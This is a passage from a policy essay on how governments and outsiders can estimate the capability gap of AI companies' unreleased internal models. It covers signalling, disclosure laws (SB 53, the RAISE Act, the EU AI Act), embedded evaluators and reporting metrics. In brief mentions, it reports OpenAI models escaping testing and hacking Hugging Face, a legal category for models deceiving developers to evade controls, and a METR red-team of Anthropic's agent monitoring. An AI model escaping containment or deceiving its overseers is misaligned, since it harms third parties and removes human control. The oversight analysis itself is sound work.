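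In Quek's experiments, a low cost made a signal no more credible than a free one for three of the four types of costly signal, while a high cost made it much more credible. The exception was reducible costs, which increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured what people believed, so they show which signals persuade an audience but not whether those signals are reliable.

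CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types of costly signal to AI in 2023. It counted public commitments to test models as tied hands, and tools that track chip use in data centres as installment costs. It also warned that companies may view these costs differently from governments, so officials can misread a company's signals.

### Which signals are easiest to distort?

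The table puts the main signals in a rough order, starting with those that are cheapest to exaggerate.

| Signal | How a company could exaggerate it | How it could hide the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Rumours and staff surveys | Brief reporters or ask a flattering question | Say nothing |
| Lines of code | Count wordy or useless code | Publish no figures |
| Job adverts | Advertise jobs it does not mean to fill | Recruit privately |
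| Its own benchmark scores | Tune its models to the tests | Publish no scores |
| Patents | Pay to file on minor methods | File nothing |
| Accounts in a share offering | Misstate them and risk lawsuits | Report research within broader categories |
| Revenue | Persuade customers to pay more | Keep the best model off the market |
| Data centres | Build one | Rent capacity in another company's buildings |
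| Proof of a famous conjecture | Have people find the proof and credit the model | Publish nothing |

The proof is the hardest signal to fake, so outsiders should take a published proof seriously. It is also one of the easiest to hide, so they should read little into the absence of one. Data centres are hard to fake or hide, but they are only loosely related to how good a hidden model is. Todd prefers revenue to benchmarks because customers have to pay real money, which makes revenue the hardest measure to game. Revenue is therefore good evidence about the models customers can buy, but it may not change at all when a company starts using a better model internally.

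A signal that is hard to fake can also expose distortion in the others. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he relied on electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because he did not trust official growth figures. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) used night-time light to check such figures. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the study covered 184 countries and found that the same growth in light came with higher reported economic growth in autocracies than in democracies. The result implies that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report a true rate of 2% as 2.7%.

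Differences in economic structure and level of development, which could lead autocracies to use light differently, did not explain the gap. It was also larger where governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which is harder to explain without manipulation.

There are too few leading AI companies for a comparison like this. An outsider could instead follow one company over time and check whether its statements diverge from harder evidence when its incentives change, for example before a share offering or as it nears a safety threshold.

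### When a company knows what outsiders are watching

A measure usually becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Some companies will inflate a figure a lot and others hardly at all, so outsiders can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from each. Suppose that a signal's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and that these differences add an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The total standard deviation rises to about 11 points, and the signal should get only a fifth of its former weight.

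Job adverts are informative today partly because AI companies write them to fill jobs. If regulators started investigating every company that stopped advertising for experienced researchers, a company could keep a few old adverts online at almost no cost.

The measures Anthropic has proposed to publish could have the same problem. They cover how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow down. Much of that shift might be real, but if an agreement capped the share of compute for research, a company could also lower its reported share by running experiments on chips it counts as serving customers.

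A measure is more likely to stay reliable if the company needs it to be accurate for its own work, as the German army needed accurate serial numbers on its tanks. An AI company has to know how good its unreleased models are and what its chips are doing, so the records it keeps for its own managers should be harder to distort than figures it prepares for outsiders.

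## What can governments find out by asking?

Economists studying processes that firms kept secret eventually asked the firms about them. Many countries now run official innovation surveys, in which firms report improvements that never appear in a patent. Governments have also begun to question AI companies about their internal models, but mostly about the models' dangers and hardly at all about their capabilities.

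### How statisticians ask about processes

The surveys follow the *Oslo Manual* (2018), guidelines from the OECD and the EU's statistical office. It defines a business process innovation as a new or improved process that differs significantly from the firm's earlier ones and that the firm has brought into use. Unlike a product innovation, it doesn't have to reach the market, so an internal-only model counts from the day staff start working with it. The manual lists six business functions that a process can serve, including developing products and processes, which covers a model that does AI research.

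EU countries run the Community Innovation Survey every two years. Firms say whether they introduced a new or improved process in each business function during the past three years, and roughly what they spent on innovation. The US Census Bureau asks similar questions, and firms have to answer. In return, the law allows the bureau to use the answers only for statistics, so it can't pass them to a regulator. An employee who leaks them risks up to five years in prison. The bureau also withholds any figure that would let a reader work out one firm's answer.

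Confidentiality removes a reason to lie, but honest answers can still be wrong. Each firm decides what "significantly" means. The person who fills in the form at a large company may not know what its researchers are doing, and may count a process that is really four years old. Every leading AI company would truthfully answer yes every time, so a government would have to ask for quantities, as the German survey does with cost savings.

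Confidentiality is also harder to keep with so few companies. Suppose three of them report their acceleration factors in confidence, and a statistician publishes only the average, 1.6. A company whose own factor is 1.2 can work out that its two rivals average 1.8. If one rival has already published a figure of 2, the other's must be 1.6. *Beyond benchmarks* (Mogensen and Stockton) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR has the same doubt about pooled figures, because with so few companies people could guess the individual ones.

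### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and reports to the office in writing.

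A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A company can report that this risk is low without describing how good its model is, so a company with no capability gap and one that is a year ahead could write the same summary.

Few people will read the summaries. They are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need them. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to include the summaries. The law also lets the office pass incident and whistleblower reports to the governor or the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries.

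The incident rules are narrow too. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

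A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that late amendments weakened the bill, for example by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has to file a report under it yet. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes duties that closely resemble California's, including confidential summaries every three months. But companies must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and the new oversight office may share the summaries with other agencies. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, companies need the office's agreement to submit the summaries on a different schedule. The office can also write further reporting rules, which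 may be its most useful power.

Companies must register with the office by the day the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a law of this kind.

The European rules are harder to apply to internal models, but Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the EU's AI Act probably covers them. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. The Act's narrow exemption for scientific research shouldn't protect a model that helps build commercial ones.

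The Act's code of practice requires signatories to assess risks over a model's whole life and to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on capabilities when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the office to get mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. This seems inconsistent with their reading of the recital, since a model that counts as being on the market should also need the detailed report, though this remains untested.

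One rule in the Act could give early warning, because it requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10^25 calculations in training. The notice can come well before release, but it would give only the model's scale and not its abilities. It's also doubtful whether the rule covers a model that the company never plans to offer in Europe.

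| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Regular report on internal models | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Mainly the safety framework |
| How often | Every three months, or a schedule the company sets | Every three months from 2027 | When the framework changes |
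| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Must the company disclose capability before release? | No | No | Probably not |

### Where the rules miss internal models

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses to laws written for products, which a company develops first and then sells. Both state laws require a company to review its safety measures before it uses a model "extensively" inside the firm, but neither defines the word. Use of a model can grow from a few experiments to daily use by everyone at the firm without a clear point at which the review becomes mandatory.

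An internal model also keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe one that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. The company decides which changes are large enough to report, so it can treat each as minor even if together they matter a great deal. Quarterly reports help only somewhat, because at the pace METR's graph showed for Anthropic, about 29 points a year, the best internal model gains about 7 points between reports.

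Regulators also can't check much of what they receive, because the state laws require summaries but not the underlying test results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. But Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in the law, and Singer and colleagues agree that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

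Kwon and Casper also worry that officials can't demand a model they don't know exists. This would limit a bill before the US Senate that would let the Department of Energy demand a company's code, training data and models. The problem is serious with an obscure developer but smaller with OpenAI or Anthropic, because an official who knows the company can ask for a list of its models. The bill's bigger weakness is that its ban on unapproved deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

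The paper suggests basing a company's duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, or on how much computing the company has used to run it. A company can argue about whether it relies on a model, but its computing records are harder to dispute. A limit on computing would also give regulators a date when the duties begin, though it might cover a harmless model that staff use a lot and miss a dangerous one that they rarely use.

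### A list of questions

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the reports cover the capabilities of internal models, how staff use them, the safeguards and the company's own rules. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, giving the public a general summary and regulators or trusted evaluators the details.

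The questions also cover public models that a company uses for sensitive work, such as writing training code, because the dangers don't depend on whether customers can buy the model. That is sensible for safety, but an outsider estimating the capability gap between public and unreleased models would need separate answers for the unreleased ones.

If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

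- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to internal models
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Only the question about differing abilities concerns the capability gap, and it asks for a broad description. The full list also includes scores on public tests of AI research and programming, and the share of internal computing that goes to internal models. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave that question a lower priority and left it out. That may be right for safety, but for estimating the release lag, the answer would have been more useful than anything on their list, because outsiders usually have to guess when use began.

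They acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if nobody checks, but think the incentive to mislead is weak because the reports leave a written record. That record makes an outright lie risky, but it does much less to deter vague answers, like Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not doubled its pace when one private indicator stood at 1.97.

### Sending someone in

An evaluator inside the company can ask follow-up questions and find things the company doesn't know. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could not have reported these in a questionnaire because it didn't know about them. Charnock and colleagues also mention a METR risk report from May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most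 capable internal models.

Such visits are becoming more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and it gives other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. How narrowly Anthropic redacts will matter a lot, since it removed most of METR's strongest evidence from the assessment published that autumn.

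Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. But an AI company can let its agreement with an evaluator lapse, while a bank can't send away its examiners, who work for the government.

Research on banks also suggests that an inspection can go out of date within months. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), Cole and Gunther compared examiners' confidential ratings with a statistical model that used only the banks' regular financial reports. Once a rating was more than two quarters old, the model usually predicted bank survival better than the rating did. AI companies change faster than banks, so a rating of their models would probably go out of date sooner. However, the statistical model worked because every bank had to file standard accounts, and AI companies file nothing comparable about their models.

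Governments can test models themselves. In August 2024 the American government's AI safety institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Both companies have also let CAISI and its British counterpart attack unreleased versions of their safeguards. These tests exposed weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. The arrangements are voluntary. Testing before a release tends to reveal the capability gap just before the release closes it, and may miss a model that the company never plans to sell.

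### Orders and whistleblowers

The US government briefly had a stronger right to ask. An executive order of October 2023 required companies training models using more than 10^26 calculations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government, even for models they had not released. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Subpoenas can force a company to hand over documents it wrote for its own managers, which are better evidence than an answer it drafts for a regulator. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy for an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month, the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to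 Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

Such an investigation has to concern a suspected offence. A company that keeps a good model to itself isn't cheating consumers, though it might be if it misdescribed the model. The commission can also order companies to answer questions for a study without suspecting them of an offence, which suits this purpose better. It used that power in January 2024 to question Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their partnerships, and published a report a year later. That's too slow for estimating a gap that lasts a few months, but the same orders could require regular answers.

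Employees may volunteer information without a government order. SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains the models may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation.

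Critics said late amendments to California's AI law narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from coverage. Kwon and Casper found no comparable protections in New York's law.

Even an employee with full whistleblower protection could not safely report a large capability gap as such, because being far ahead is neither a violation nor, by itself, a catastrophic risk. Whistleblowers are more useful for checking other sources. A company has good reason to write its quarterly summary carefully if it knows that any of several hundred people could contradict it.

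### What companies could lose by answering

Companies can fairly claim that some of these answers are trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that rivals could learn from a report about a new training run long before release, or see how a company divides its computing power. They suggest giving such details to regulators first and publishing them later, or publishing only rounded or relative figures. This works better for test scores than for descriptions of how a model helps with training, which could save a rival months of work. Rivals learn from a test score that something is possible but not how to do it, and companies already reveal that much when they announce a proof.

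Publication could also speed up the race that worries regulators. If one company reports that it has moved a large share of its chips to internal research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures private, which would prevent this pressure only as long as nobody leaks them.

A government file on the best models of every leading company would be a valuable target for theft, and sharing it adds to the risk. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. If each office had a 2% chance of a leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 6% with three offices and 64% with fifty.

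Cost is a weaker objection. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of the work to go into setting up a list of internal models and a routine for reporting on them. The companies already run most of the tests for their own use. Regulators may find it harder to afford staff who understand the answers. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

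The shortage of experts also makes regulators more likely to be captured, meaning that they come to see things as the companies do. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected their advice, but it shows how small the pool of experts is. American law partly addresses this problem in banking by barring senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the government. A similar rule for AI would help, but it would make some experts less willing to work for a regulator.

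Cotra doubts that confidential reporting would be enough. According to Mogensen and Stockton, she argues that because researchers are still working out which indicators matter, a small agency would struggle to interpret them alone or to convince anyone if it raised an alarm. She compares this to a pandemic in which only the government has the infection data.

This is a strong argument for publishing test scores but a much weaker one for publishing details of training, which few people need in order to judge how fast AI is improving. Delaying publication doesn't fully settle the matter either, because with a release lag of about three and a half months, a score published three months late reaches the public at almost the same time as the model.

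### The numbers worth asking for

A government that could get only a few figures should choose the ones that outsiders estimate worst. The capability gap is roughly the pace of progress times the lag, and if the errors in the two are independent,

(relative error of gap)² ≈ (relative error of pace)² + (relative error of lag)².

Suppose an outsider thinks a company improves its models by 2.4 points a month, give or take 0.8, and releases them after 4 months, give or take 2. The gap is then 9.6 points, give or take about 5.8.

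| What the company reports accurately | Remaining uncertainty in the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8 points |
| Its pace of progress | 4.8 points |
| Its release lag | 3.2 points |
| Scores of its best internal model and the best public one, each accurate to 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

The best single figure for governments to request is the score of the company's best internal model, alongside the best public model's score on the same tests with the same computing budget. Cotra similarly wants companies to publish their highest internal score on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, so that they can't wait for a convenient moment. An evaluator should choose the tests and keep some secret, because a company could otherwise tune a model to do well or badly on them. The tests also have to be hard enough that neither model scores near 100%, since that would hide the gap between them.

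Companies should report each model's score with the date when most of their staff got access to the model. The date reveals almost nothing about how the model works, and an evaluator can check it against the company's access records. After a few reports, the dated scores would show the pace of progress, including for models that the company never releases.

Scores and dates don't show how many copies of a model are running, so governments could also ask what share of a company's computing power goes to research and other internal work. In the earlier example, an outsider who subtracted customer use and known training from a company's total was left with 40 units of hidden compute, give or take 25. If the company reported that share as 40%, the uncertainty would fall to 8 units, all of it from the estimate of the total. The figure would also help show whether Anthropic's researchers sped up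 because of better AI or because they got more chips.

Cotra would add the share of code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. This share would show how far people have withdrawn from the work, which matters for safety. But a company could raise it by trusting the same model more, so it is weaker evidence of a capability gap.

None of the three laws clearly requires a company to report any of these figures for a model it keeps to itself. New York's office may be able to require them without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets it add reporting requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency".
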